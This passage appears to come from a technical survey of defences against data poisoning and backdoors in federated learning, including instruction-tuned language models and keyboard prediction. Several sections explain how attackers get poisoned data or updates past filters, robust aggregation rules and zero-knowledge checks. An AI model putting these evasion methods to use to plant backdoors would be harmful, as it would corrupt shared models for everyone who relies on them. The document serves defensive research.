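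In the CIFAR-10 test below, each data holder had a 60% chance of being noisy, meaning that between half and all of its examples had random labels. The CIFAR-100 test used a similar collection with 100 classes and milder noise. The data were heterogeneous in both tests.

| Filter | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (federated averaging) | 67.8% | 64.8% |
| Each data holder fits its own | 81.3% | 71.4% |
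| Average over this round's participants | 83.2% | 73.1% |
| Average over all data holders | 85.3% | 74.5% |

The first row overstates the benefit of filtering, because FedDiv also relabels some suspect examples and changes the training in other ways. The other three rows differ only in the filter. The CIFAR-10 results varied by two to four points between runs, so the gain from sharing is clearer on CIFAR-100.

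Local cleaning helps less when the label errors are real rather than artificial. On Clothing1M, a set of clothing pictures with naturally occurring label errors, FedDiv reached 73.0%, against 70.5% for plain federated averaging. *Labeling Chaos to Learning Harmony* (2022) reports that another set of local corrections improved recognition by 22% on average with 60% artificial label noise, but by 9% on data that people had mislabelled. One reason may be that the real datasets contain fewer errors. People's mistakes also follow patterns, such as confusing two similar garments, and a model can learn a pattern more easily than random noise.

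Sending only the curves still carries some privacy risk, although Li and colleagues write that it avoids any. The server can learn from $\pi_2$ roughly what share of a hospital's labels is wrong, and it stores each data holder's latest curves separately. Averaging over only the current round would require just a weighted sum, which secure aggregation could supply. Judging by the table, this change would lower accuracy by one and a half to two points.

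FedDiv is less useful against poisoning. A data holder with fewer than 10% suspect examples trains on all of its data. This keeps difficult but correct examples. However, if 9% of someone's data were poisoned, the poisons would stay in even if the filter flagged every one. The experiments tested FedDiv on random label errors but not on attacks, and a backdoored example can have a low loss, so the filter may miss it. Other designs have the same aim but filter differently. *FedCova* (2026) describes one that first sorts data holders into clean and noisy groups, and another in which each device trains two models that learn from each other.

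### Scoring questions and answers

When people fine-tune a language model on instructions, the examples are pairs of questions and answers, and an answer can be bad in many ways without being a wrong label. Du, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FedDQC*, score each pair by how much the question helps the model to predict the answer:

$$s(q,a) = L(a) - L(a \mid q)$$

$L(a)$ is the model's loss on the answer alone, and $L(a \mid q)$ is its loss on the answer given the question. Suppose an answer about insulin has a loss of 40 alone and 25 after a question about diabetes. The score is the difference, 15. If a bug attaches the same answer to a question about fractures, the loss stays near 40 and the score is close to zero.

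Each data holder computes these scores with the shared model, drops the pairs below a threshold that is the same for everyone, and sorts the rest. Training begins with the highest-scoring pairs and moves to lower ones in stages. The data holders rescore their remaining pairs before each stage, because a better model separates good pairs from bad ones more clearly. They don't send any scores or counts back to the server.

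The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on datasets in which half the pairs were artificially bad. On medical questions, accuracy fell from 75.0% with clean data to 68.1% with the mixed data, and the filter brought it back to 75.1%. The filter did equally well when the data holders' data differed. Scoring took about 1% of the training time, roughly three minutes in a five-hour run.

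On real conversations, where nobody had added bad pairs, every method kept 70% of the data. The score on a standard test of chat quality rose from 4.48 with all the data to 4.78 with this filter, but two rival filters lowered it to 4.44. Du and colleagues attribute one of those drops to the rival's fixed validation set, which could not represent such varied conversations. A badly chosen filter can therefore be worse than no filter, and the people running the server, who never see the removed examples, may find this out only from the finished model.

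The server also has to choose the threshold without seeing the data. In the experiments, thresholds within a fairly wide range gave similar results, and losing too much data hurt more than keeping some bad pairs, which favors a lenient threshold. However, the score measures whether an answer fits its question, not whether it is harmful. Poisoned pairs that teach a model to comply with dangerous requests would probably score high, because their answers fit the questions very well. Du and colleagues did not test any attacks.

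### Duplicates across data holders

A data holder can't tell from its own records whether another holder has the same records. This matters for poisoning because an attacker may plant one document with many data holders, each of which sees it only once.

Private set intersection lets several parties find the records they have in common without showing each other the rest. In a simple version, the data holders agree on a secret key and use it to turn every record into a random-looking fingerprint. They send the fingerprints to a helper who doesn't have the key. Identical records give identical fingerprints, so the helper can report the matches without reading any record. (Ordinary fingerprints without a key would not be safe, because the helper could compute the fingerprints of guessed records and look for them.)

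*Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)* (2024) builds on a protocol of this family that lets each data holder find which of its records also occur elsewhere. The data holders then remove the surplus copies before training. With 50 data holders, datasets of 2¹⁹ records (about 524,000) and 30% duplicates, one version took 1,160 seconds and another 7,653. The faster version gave the data holders more work (641 seconds, compared with 111 for the slower one), so the slower one may suit weaker devices better. *Deduplication-while-Training* (2026) instead removes duplicates during training.

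This kind of matching finds only exact copies, so an attacker can evade it by changing one character in each copy. It also reveals some information by design, because a hospital that learns which of its records are duplicates learns that those patients have been treated elsewhere. A dishonest participant could enter guessed records to find out whether anyone else has them.

### When a data holder skips the filter

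All these methods rely on data holders to do as the server asks. An attacker who controls the software can skip the filter, train on poisoned examples and report a plausible number of removals. Data holders can also lie before training starts. Li, Guo and colleagues' (2024) survey of attacks, *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, describes participants who exaggerate their data and computing resources to be selected.

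Sharing a filter also lets the attacker weaken everyone else's. In the ten-point example, suppose one of the nine clean data holders reports 10,000 as its sum of squares instead of about 10. The pooled standard deviation rises to 10.1 and the cut-off to 30.7, so the data holder with the faulty sensor keeps all five poisoned points. Secure aggregation hides who sent the false figure. FedDiv's weighted average of curves has the same weakness.

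Even an attacker who runs the filter can get poisoned data past it. The server has to send out the filter's rule and threshold, so the attacker can test poisoned examples locally and keep the ones that pass.

### Proving that the data passed

A data holder could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its data satisfy the agreed rule. It first commits to the data by publishing a short fingerprint, which keeps the data secret but prevents the holder from substituting other data later. It then proves that the data behind the fingerprint satisfy the rule.

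In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to water plants that jointly train a cyberattack detector. The rules come from physics. A running pump moves water at roughly its usual rate, a stopped pump moves none, and a tank's level changes with what flows in and out. They derived such rules from clean recordings, with tolerances for noise, and rejected any batch of training data in which more than 1% of the rows broke a rule. None of 25 honest datasets failed this test.

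Three of ten simulated plants acted as attackers. They inserted recordings of real attacks, presented as normal operation, so that the detector would learn to ignore them. In runs where this did measurable damage under federated averaging, the detector's recall on the chosen attacks fell by an average of 11.7 percentage points. When attackers who knew the rules altered their data to satisfy them, 38 of 60 batches got through. But the alterations weakened the poison, and this combined with the rejection of the other batches removed 78% of the damage, averaged over five ways of combining updates (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%).

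In the zero-knowledge version, a plant commits to a batch of 1,024 rows, the server picks 32 of them at random, and the plant proves that at most one of the 32 breaks a rule. The proof takes 12 seconds and 3.8 GB of memory to produce, and the server checks it in 0.29 seconds. Honest batches passed 98.5% of the time, and the test caught 99.8% of crudely falsified batches, in which more than a fifth of the rows broke a rule. The test is much weaker against small amounts of poison. A batch in which 3% of the rows break a rule, three times the permitted share, would pass about 75% of the time.

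The proof also does not cover the update. A plant can commit to an honest batch, prove that it is honest, and then train on a different one, a limit that Nijsse and colleagues acknowledge. To rule this out, the plant would have to prove the training step as well, which takes billions of elementary arithmetic conditions per iteration, compared with about 300,000 for their proof. Proofs about the updates themselves do not check the training data.

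Few kinds of data have rules as strict as these. No conservation law connects a photograph to its label, for example. Even on recordings from a boiler and steam turbine, the method found almost no usable relations and admitted every batch.

### Correctly processed, authentic and true

Suppose a hospital contributes a chest X-ray labeled "no pneumonia", along with a proof that the agreed filter ran. The proof shows that the image and label passed the filter, but not where they came from. The hospital could have generated images on a computer and picked one that passes.

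Signing data at the source guards against invented records. If an X-ray machine digitally signs every image with a secret key, the hospital can prove in zero knowledge that the signature is valid without showing the image. This establishes that a machine with that key produced the image and that nobody has changed it since. But the machine may be badly calibrated, someone may have X-rayed the wrong patient, and the signature doesn't cover a label that a doctor adds later. The hospital can also select a misleading set of authentic images, for example by leaving out every mild case.

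In the water plants, each check can catch problems that the other misses. If an attacker cuts up genuine recordings and reorders them, the result passes the physical check because only the rows at the joins break a rule. Signatures over consecutive time stamps would expose the cuts. In one recorded attack, a tank's reported level fell while the flow meters showed that it was filling. If the sensor itself had signed the false level, the signature would have been valid, and only the physical rule would have caught the error. An uncut recording of an attack, presented as normal operation, may pass both checks if no rule covers the sensors involved. In the recordings from one plant, nine rules covered 20 of the 35 attacks.

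Hardware attestation can connect the data to the update. If the filter and the training software run in an enclave on the data holder's own device, the chip can certify that these programs computed the update from these signed inputs. This closes the gap in the water plants' proof, probably with much less computation than a proof of training, but everyone has to trust a chip held by a possible attacker. Nijsse and colleagues point out that an enclave attests to a computation, not to the validity of its input. Even with all three safeguards, the training data would still include an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia that a doctor mistakenly labelled "no pneumonia".

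A proof about a record can't establish whether the example is true, because that depends on facts outside the record. Someone has to compare the record with another source, such as a second reading by a different doctor or a later test result.

### Organisations and phones

Local cleaning is easier in cross-silo settings because organisations have better means of doing it. A hospital employs people who are already allowed to read the records, and they can check what the filter removed and correct the threshold. A contract can require a second reading of doubtful labels and allow an auditor to visit. A hospital also has enough examples to compute meaningful statistics, and it takes part in round after round, which suits the stored curves of FedDiv and the staged training of Du and colleagues. A phone that takes part once fits neither design well, and 3.8 GB is a lot of memory for a phone to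 use on one proof.

But an organisation that has signed a contract can still send poisoned data without knowing it, if an intruder has tampered with the data. The contract gives the organisation a reason to be careful but does not restrain the intruder. Nijsse and colleagues cite an industry report that ransomware groups spent 42 days on average inside industrial networks.

Local filtering on phones is also more promising than the conclusion suggests. A preprocessing bug that inverts images won't change to evade a filter, and the phones' owners have no reason to turn the filter off. If the server uses secure aggregation to count how many images are removed in each version of the app, a jump in one version would point engineers to the bug without showing them any pictures. A local filter can also hinder attackers who don't control any participating phone. Someone who sends poisoned messages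 to other people, hoping that their keyboards will learn from them, can't turn off the filter on those phones and has to get every message past it. The filter offers no protection against someone who controls the phone's training software.

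## Judging data holders by their model updates

A server cannot tell whether a data holder has run a filter, but in the basic form of federated learning it receives every holder's model update and can compare the updates in place of the data, which it may not read. To do this, the operator must go without secure aggregation, and that exposes the data holders to attacks that reconstruct examples from updates. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 federated learning platforms. Five of the nine from industry don't list secure aggregation, although some of these offer other ways of encrypting updates. Only three of the 14 list any rule for resisting bad updates.

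### Medians, trimmed means and Krum

Suppose five data holders train a model with a single parameter. Four honest ones report updates of +0.4, +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1, and an attacker reports −10. The honest updates average +0.2, but the average of all five is −1.84. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule whose result a minority of bad updates cannot move far.

The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter $p$ separately and uses the middle one of the $n$ reported values:

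$$g[p] = \operatorname{median}\big(g_1[p], \dots, g_n[p]\big)$$

In the example this gives +0.2. The trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, drops the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest, and averages the rest. If $g_{(i)}[p]$ is the $i$-th smallest value,

$$g[p] = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} g_{(i)}[p]$$

With $k = 1$ the server drops −10 and +0.4 and gets +0.13. The result would be the same if the attacker sent any other value below −0.1, so the attacker gains nothing by exaggerating. But the trimmed mean is still about 0.07 below the honest average, and an attacker can push in the same direction in every round.

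Krum, a rule from 2017, chooses one complete update and discards the others. The operator first assumes that at most $f$ data holders are malicious. The server then scores each update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours,

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in \Gamma_i} \lVert g_j - g_i \rVert_2^2$$

where $\Gamma_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $g_i$, and uses the update with the lowest score. With five data holders and $f = 1$, each score covers two neighbours. The update +0.3 wins with a score of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, while −10 scores about 202. Krum has to compare every pair of updates, which for 1,000 data holders means about half a million distances between vectors that may have millions of entries.

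All three rules require an honest majority, and Krum and the trimmed mean also need a limit on the number of attackers. The rules also assume that all honest data come from the same distribution, which is rarely true in federated learning. Ten of the 17 defences reviewed in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), make this assumption.

### Comparing updates with a clean dataset

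*FLTrust* gives the server a standard of its own. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the operator collect a small clean dataset, for instance 100 examples that employees have labelled by hand. In each round the server trains on these examples just as a data holder would and obtains its own update, $g_0$. It gives each data holder a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, or zero if the cosine is negative:

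$$T_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right)$$

It then rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes an average weighted by trust:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0). A data holder who sends (0.8, 0.6) gets a trust score of 0.8. An attacker who sends (−50, 0) gets zero. But an honest holder who sends (0, 1) also gets zero, because their data affect only the second parameter, which the server's update from the clean dataset leaves unchanged.

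Cao and colleagues compared the rules on several datasets. In the test below, 100 data holders trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data, and 20 of them were malicious. The attackers knew the honest updates and the aggregation rule. Krum and the trimmed mean were given the exact number of attackers. The first three columns of figures show the share of ordinary test images the model misclassified. Random guessing among the ten classes would misclassify 90%.

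| Rule | No attack | Wrong labels | Most damaging untargeted attack | Success of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 16% | 21% | 90% | 100% |
| Krum | 54% | 56% | 90% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 27% | 72% | 96% |
| Median | 25% | 45% | 82% | 96% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 18% | 20% | 2% |

The column for wrong labels comes closest to the problem of data sanitisation, because the attackers changed only their data and ran the normal training software. Plain averaging did better than all three older rules on CIFAR-10, so an operator who installed one of them against mislabelled data would have made the model worse. On movement recordings from the phones of 30 real users, however, wrong labels raised the error of plain averaging from 3% to 17%, while the error of the trimmed mean rose only from 4% to 5% and that of the median stayed at 5%.

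FLTrust performed far better than the others, as long as its clean dataset resembled the data holders' data. When 60% of the clean images came from a single class, the most damaging attack raised the error to 68%. At 80%, the model did no better than guessing even without an attack. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, which had its employees type on its keyboard to create a clean dataset. Those employees probably write about different things from most of the keyboard's users, and nobody can check this without reading the users' messages.

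FLTrust has a mathematical guarantee that holds for any number of malicious data holders. But the guarantee assumes that the clean dataset and every data holder's data come from the same distribution, and that the loss is shaped like a simple bowl, which a neural network's loss is not.

### Grouping updates by direction

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) is designed mainly against backdoors and doesn't need a clean dataset. A backdoored model may differ from honest models in direction, in length or in neither, and FLAME has a separate step for each case.

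The server first computes the cosine distance between every pair of locally trained models $W_i$ and $W_j$:

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\langle W_i, W_j\rangle}{\lVert W_i\rVert\,\lVert W_j\rVert}$$

A clustering algorithm then looks for a dense group that contains more than half of the models, and the server rejects every model outside it. Earlier defences often split the updates into two groups and removed the smaller one, which discards honest updates when there is no attack. They could also fail against several simultaneous backdoors, because poisoned and honest models might be put in the same group. FLAME can reject any number of separate outliers, or none.

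In the second step, the server measures how far each model has moved from the previous shared model $G$. It takes the median of these distances, $S$, and shortens every longer update to that length:

$$W_i' = G + (W_i - G)\cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{S}{\lVert W_i - G\rVert}\right)$$

It averages the results with equal weights, since a data holder could lie about the size of its dataset. Finally, it adds random noise to every parameter to blur what remains of backdoors whose updates were too similar to honest ones for the first two steps to remove. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that no filter can detect every backdoored model, because the attacker controls both the direction and the length of the updates it sends.

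The noise has a standard deviation of $\lambda S$, where

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set the strength of a differential privacy guarantee. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, values that would give fairly strong privacy, $\lambda$ is about 4.8. Each single parameter would receive noise almost five times as large as a typical complete update, and the model would learn nothing. Nguyen and colleagues report that FLAME removed backdoors in tests on images, word prediction and network intrusions with a negligible loss of ordinary performance. The noise in those tests must have been much weaker, and so must the formal guarantee. The proof itself covers only linear models.

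FLAME assumes that fewer than half of the data holders are malicious. It makes no explicit assumption about how honest data vary, but its first step depends on that variation. If 60 of 100 honest data holders write in one language and 40 in another, and the two groups' models point in sufficiently different directions, the server rejects all 40.

### Five poisoned examples out of 500

Averaging training examples into one update removes most of the evidence about individual examples. Suppose a data holder has 500 examples, five of them poisoned, and the gradient of a poisoned example differs from that of a clean one by 10 units. The holder's average gradient moves by (5 × 10)/500 = 0.1. If honest data holders differ from each other by 0.5, this shift can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. A threshold strict enough to catch it would also reject nearly every honest holder.

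A filter with access to the examples could detect the poisons much more easily. If the gradients of clean examples typically lie within 2 units of their average, the five poisons stand out at 10 units.

Diluting the poison weakens its effect as well as the evidence of it. In a round with 100 equally weighted data holders, a shift of 0.1 in one update moves the overall average by only 0.001. But the same poison can reach everyone, for example if an attacker sends five messages to every phone or a new version of the app has a preprocessing bug. Every update then moves by 0.1 in the same direction, and so does the average. No data holder looks unusual, so the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FLAME cannot find the problem by comparing updates. FLTrust compares each update with an outside standard, but a shift of 0.1 turns an update of length 1 by less than six degrees, which lowers its trust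 score only slightly. Even a small share of poison can be harmful, as Souly and colleagues showed with their 250 documents.

The server cannot remove the five examples even if it suspects the right data holder. It can reject the whole update, which also discards the contribution of 495 good examples. Or it can give the update less weight, which reduces the influence of good and bad examples equally. The rules are better suited to update poisoning, where no clean examples dilute the attack.

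### Honest but unusual data holders

Suppose that three of the 100 participants in a round of keyboard training have typed "insulin". The other 97 report zero for the parameters that change only when someone types that word, so the median is zero. As long as fewer than half of the participants in each round have typed the word, the keyboard never learns it from them. A trimmed mean with $k$ of three or more has the same effect. The defense against attackers therefore discards what people with diabetes could teach the keyboard about this word, even though nobody has attacked the system.

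Krum can do even more harm because it uses only one data holder's update in each round. In Cao and colleagues' test with the phones of 30 users, switching from plain averaging to Krum raised the error from 3% to 12% without any attacker. Overall figures like these can hide large losses for a few users. If a rule makes a model useless for 2% of its users and leaves it unchanged for the rest, average accuracy drops by less than two percentage points.

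Designers disagree about which pattern is suspicious. Krum selects updates that lie close to their neighbours. FoolsGold, another defence in Zhang and colleagues' survey, gives similar updates less weight, on the assumption that honest participants' updates differ and that a single attacker posing as many participants will send similar ones. Either approach can be right for a particular system, but an update does not show which one is.

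Part of this problem has no solution. Suppose that, for one parameter, 90 data holders send 0 and ten send 1. If the ten are attackers, the correct result is 0. If everyone is honest and the ten have unusual data, the correct result is the average, 0.1. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any rule must give the same result, which will be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them.

More generally, let $\alpha$ be the share of data holders who may be malicious, and $D$ the distance between the two groups of updates. The two correct answers are $\alpha D$ apart, so the error is at least $\alpha D/2$ in one situation. If all the data holders are honest, the variance of their updates is $\zeta^2 = \alpha(1-\alpha)D^2$. Substituting for $D$ gives

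$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \frac{\zeta}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}$$

This unavoidable error grows as honest data holders differ more from one another and as the server must tolerate more attackers. Further rounds don't help if both explanations fit the updates in every round.

The limit is fairly small if attackers are rare. In the example, with $\zeta$ fixed at 0.3, lowering $\alpha$ from 10% to 1% reduces the unavoidable error from 0.05 to about 0.015. But this is the error in the overall average. If the right value for ten honest people's data is 1 and the server chooses 0, it has ignored their data entirely.

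Bucketing reduces the differences between honest updates before the server judges them. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a rule such as Krum to the group averages, so an unusual but honest data holder stands out less. However, an attacker spoils the average of the whole group, so the server can tolerate fewer attackers. By the condition in Zhang and colleagues' survey, Krum can tolerate at most 48 attackers among 100 data holders, but only 23 if the updates are averaged in groups of two.

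The other way is to bring in information from outside the updates. FLTrust does this with clean data. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses at least two data holders known to be honest. The server reduces all updates to the two directions in which they vary most, as the spectral filter does with examples, and uses the distances between known honest updates to decide how close together a group should be. It then generates artificial updates around the edge of the honest group to reconnect honest holders just outside it. The method assumes that malicious updates differ from honest ones more than honest ones differ from each other. This will not always hold, because attackers have already managed to stay within the range of honest variation. Two honest holders may also be easy to find among hospitals, but in a system with a million phone users, two phones can hardly represent the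 rest.

### Ten attackers among a thousand

If attackers are rare, even an accurate test removes more honest data holders than malicious ones. Suppose that ten of 1,000 data holders are malicious, and that a test flags 90% of the malicious holders and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag nine attackers and about 50 honest data holders.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
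| Honest | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

About 85% of the rejected data holders are therefore honest. If each data holder has 500 examples and each attacker has poisoned five, the server discards about 29,000 examples to remove 45 poisoned ones, and the tenth attacker remains. The false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% for attackers to make up even half of those rejected.

Repeating the test helps only if its mistakes are random. A data holder with an unlucky selection of examples in one round will probably pass in the next. But someone who always writes in a minority language may fail every time, so a record kept over many rounds would make that person look more suspicious. Cross-device learning usually has no such record anyway.

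Engineers have only the rejected updates to check for such mistakes, and trying to reconstruct examples from them would defeat the purpose of keeping the data private. When the data holders are hospitals, someone can call a hospital whose updates keep being rejected and ask about its patients, but following up with the owners of 50 anonymous phones in every round is impractical.

An operator with the power to reject updates could also abuse it by excluding a competitor's data and blaming the filter. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), the server compares each update with the sum of all updates, rejects those whose directions differ too much, and gives outsiders a zero-knowledge proof that it followed this rule. Under the attacks they tested, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average. They chose simple comparisons because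 sorting and clustering take a lot of computation to prove. Both also take a lot of computation on encrypted updates.

The proofs deliberately hide which data holders the server excluded, and how many. This makes it harder for attackers to learn how close they are to the threshold, but it also means that an honest data holder may not find out that the server always excludes its updates. The proof shows that the server applied the rule correctly, but the rule itself can still treat some data holders unfairly.

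### How many attackers are realistic

Much of the case for taking these attacks seriously dates from 2020, when Fang and colleagues published attacks tailored to particular aggregation rules. Cao and colleagues, a group that included several of the same researchers, later ran such attacks on handwritten digits with 20% of data holders malicious. The error of a model trained with Krum rose from 10% to 91%. With the median it rose from 6% to 43%, and with the trimmed mean from 6% to 23%. The attack on Krum also succeeded with only 10% of data holders malicious.

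Also in 2020, Wang and colleagues described backdoors for rare inputs, such as digits in an old style of handwriting. Zhang and Liu explain in their survey that such inputs seldom appear in ordinary training or test data. The attack can get past a limit on the size of updates, and normal accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. It is difficult to counter without harming honest users, because a server that rejects updates about unusual handwriting to keep out the backdoor will also reject people who write that way.

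Shejwalkar and colleagues objected in 2022 that experiments of this kind gave attackers unrealistic power. Breaking into many devices takes money and effort, so a realistic attacker would control only a small share of them. Chen and colleagues agree and consider a share of 1% to 10% realistic, whereas earlier attacks often needed 20% to 50%. They also object that some attacks require knowing honest participants' updates, which an attacker on a phone would not normally know.

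Random selection makes attacks harder. If the server picks ten of 100 data holders in each round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance that at least four malicious ones are picked in a given round. Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attack over five consecutive rounds has only a 0.001% chance of happening, but this figure is correct only for one particular device. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 data holders has about a 13% chance of having at least one malicious participant in every one of the five rounds.

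Chen and colleagues reran published attacks with random selection, small shares of attackers, and data holders whose data, devices and connections varied. They conclude that idealised experiments often overstate the danger. Under the more realistic conditions, the attacks' success depended more on the dataset and fluctuated from round to round, and several attacks that had seemed reliable either lost their effect or visibly reduced ordinary accuracy. The paper is still a draft, and its simulations have only 100 data holders. It gives some reason to think that an undefended system is safer than idealised experiments suggest, but it tests only plain averaging, so it does not show whether the robust rules work.

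Flawed tests may make defences look stronger than they are, just as experiments with too many attackers may make attacks look stronger. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that around 30% used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models resist attacks unusually well. About 40% used simplistic attacks. An operator therefore can't settle the matter by comparing published attack results with published defence results.

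The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tries to compare attacks and defences under the same conditions. It combines 15 attacks with 17 defences, two datasets, two ways of training and two levels of heterogeneity, for 2,040 settings in all. On handwritten digits, carefully disguised attacks were among the most damaging to the model's accuracy. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, crude attacks such as random noise and reversed updates did more damage. A defence that works on digits may therefore fail against a crude attack on photographs. But all the simulated data holders take part in every round, so the benchmark doesn't test the protection that randomly selecting participants may provide.

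The argument about costs is convincing for falsified updates from a large population of phones. One per cent of a million phones is 10,000 devices, and breaking into that many would take considerable effort. But registering fake participants may be cheaper, and someone who only wants to poison data can send messages to honest users without breaking into any phone. In a group of five hospitals, one compromised member is 20% of the participants.

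If attackers are rare, the case for rejecting suspicious data holders is also weaker. With one malicious data holder among 1,000, the test described above would still flag about 50 honest ones. An operator who expects so few attackers has good reason to prefer a measure that applies equally to everyone, such as a limit on the length of updates, even though it will not identify the attacker.

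## Checking updates that the server may not see

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, but most robust rules need each update separately. If three data holders send 3, 5 and 4, the server sees only the total, 12. The median is 4, but updates of 0, 0 and 12 would give the same total with a median of 0, so the server cannot work out the median from the total.

Secure computation can find the median without showing anyone the updates, but comparing hidden numbers is slow. A person comparing 7,215 with 3,988 can stop after the first digit, but a secure comparison has to process every digit because, as Lesaignoux and colleagues explain, stopping early would reveal where the numbers differ. Sorting the values of 100 data holders takes at least several hundred comparisons for each parameter, and a model may have millions of parameters.

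Updates can be checked in three ways without the server seeing each one. The data holders can prove that their hidden updates stay within a limit, several servers can run a robust rule on updates that none of them can read, or the server can look at sums of updates over small groups of data holders.

### Proving that a hidden update is short

The server can announce a limit on the length of an update and require each data holder to give a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is within the limit. RoFL, EIFFeL and ACORN, three systems from 2021 to 2023, do this with a single server. Lesaignoux and colleagues describe a proof whose steps are the easiest to follow. In their system the server sees the updates and the proof is for outsiders, but a data holder can produce the same kind of proof for a hidden update.

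Suppose an update consists of the numbers 0.6 and 0.8, and its length can be at most 1. Proofs about decimals are very slow, so the data holder first multiplies all three numbers by a fixed factor, here 100, and rounds the results to whole numbers. The update becomes 60 and 80, and the limit becomes 100.

The data holder then publishes a commitment to each number $w$:

$$c = w\,G + o\,H$$

$G$ and $H$ are public elements of a mathematical group in which anyone can add, but nobody can feasibly recover the multipliers from a result. The secret random number $o$ hides $w$.

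Next, the data holder commits to the sum of squares, 60² + 80² = 10,000, and proves that this commitment fits the earlier ones. The proof relies on the fact that multiplying each commitment by the number inside it and adding the results gives another commitment, this time to the sum of squares:

$$\sum_j w_j c_j = \Big(\sum_j w_j^2\Big) G + \Big(\sum_j w_j o_j\Big) H$$

The client must still prove that the hidden sum of squares, $\nu$, is at most 10,000. It can do this by writing both $\nu$ and $10{,}000 - \nu$ in binary with a fixed number of digits, committing to every digit, and proving that each is 0 or 1. If $\nu$ were more than 10,000, $10{,}000 - \nu$ would be negative and could not be written this way.

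The data holder must also prove that each entry lies within a permitted range, because the arithmetic wraps around. For example, 45² is 2,025, which leaves a remainder of 5 modulo 101. Without the range proof, an attacker could submit an entry of 45 and have its square counted as only 5.

To combine the proof with secure aggregation, the data holders can choose random numbers $o$ that cancel in the total, as the masks do. When the server adds everyone's commitments for one parameter, it gets $G$ multiplied by the sum of the updates, and it finds this sum by searching through the possible values. If a data holder's proof fails, the server can treat that data holder as having dropped out.

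These proofs can take a long time. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVEFL*, report that RoFL needed 278 seconds and 0.8 GB of traffic for a model with 62,000 parameters, and 79 minutes and 11.4 GB for one with 818,000. Prio, an older system, spreads the check over two or more servers. Each data holder splits both its update and its proof into shares, and the servers verify the proof together by exchanging a few short messages. But for 100,000 parameters, each data holder must send 59 MB, compared with 0.4 MB for the update alone.

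ELSA uses two servers and shifts much of the traffic to them, though it is unclear how much. For 100 data holders and 100,000 parameters, Kasyap and colleagues put it at 1.28 GB per server, while Chandran, Önen and Schneider, in *FLiPD*, put the traffic between the servers at 9 GB. Both papers present competing systems, so their figures for ELSA are only a rough guide. More recent designs include PINE, which checks the length of secret-shared updates, and Armadillo, which is meant to stop malicious data holders from disrupting a single server's sum.

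Some of these comparisons use an easier check that limits an update's largest entry instead of its length. This limit is much looser, because an update with 100,000 entries, each as large as 0.01, can have a length of 0.01 × √100,000, or about 3.2.

### Five attackers who obey the limit

Suppose 100 data holders each send an update of length at most 1 in a round, and five of them are malicious. If the five agree to send updates of length 1 in the same direction, they move the average by (5 × 1)/100 = 0.05, and all five of their proofs are valid.

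This is small in a single round, but the attackers can push in the same direction every round. Suppose the 95 honest updates also have length 1 but point in random directions. They mostly cancel, so their contribution to the average has a length of about √95/100, or 0.1. Over 100 rounds, random steps of this size add up to a distance of about 1, while the attackers' steps add up to 5.

Honest updates must partly agree, rather than point in random directions, for the model to learn anything. But honest data holders have hardly any examples with the attacker's trigger, so their updates do little to counteract a backdoor. A stricter limit on update length would reduce the attackers' influence, but it would also shorten honest updates and slow training. And poisoned examples usually produce an update of ordinary length, which passes any limit that honest participants can meet.

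### Running robust rules on several servers

With two or more servers, the data holders can send shares of their updates, and the servers can run a robust rule on the shares. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi proposed a simple version in 2020. Two servers compute the squared distance between every pair of updates without reading the updates, and one server receives the distances. Krum needs only these distances to select updates. The servers then reveal only the combined result, but the distances still show one server which data holders resemble each other.

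In *SAFEFL*, Gehlhar, Marx and colleagues (2023) measured the overhead the rule adds. They tested 14 ways of combining updates. Of the three that held up best against attacks, they chose FLTrust because it was the easiest to compute securely. They then ran it for 50 rounds on movement recordings from 30 phone users, with a simple linear classifier and a fast local network between the servers.

| Servers | What one server may do | Traffic, plain averaging | Traffic, FLTrust | Time, plain averaging | Time, FLTrust |
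|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Study what it receives | 82 GB | 1,280 GB | 0.38 h | 0.65 h |
| 2 | Break the rules | 1,216 GB | 19,087 GB | 3.56 h | 8.27 h |
| 3 | Study what it receives | 1 GB | 16 GB | 0.12 h | 0.27 h |
| 3 | Break the rules | 4 GB | 63 GB | 0.33 h | 0.49 h |

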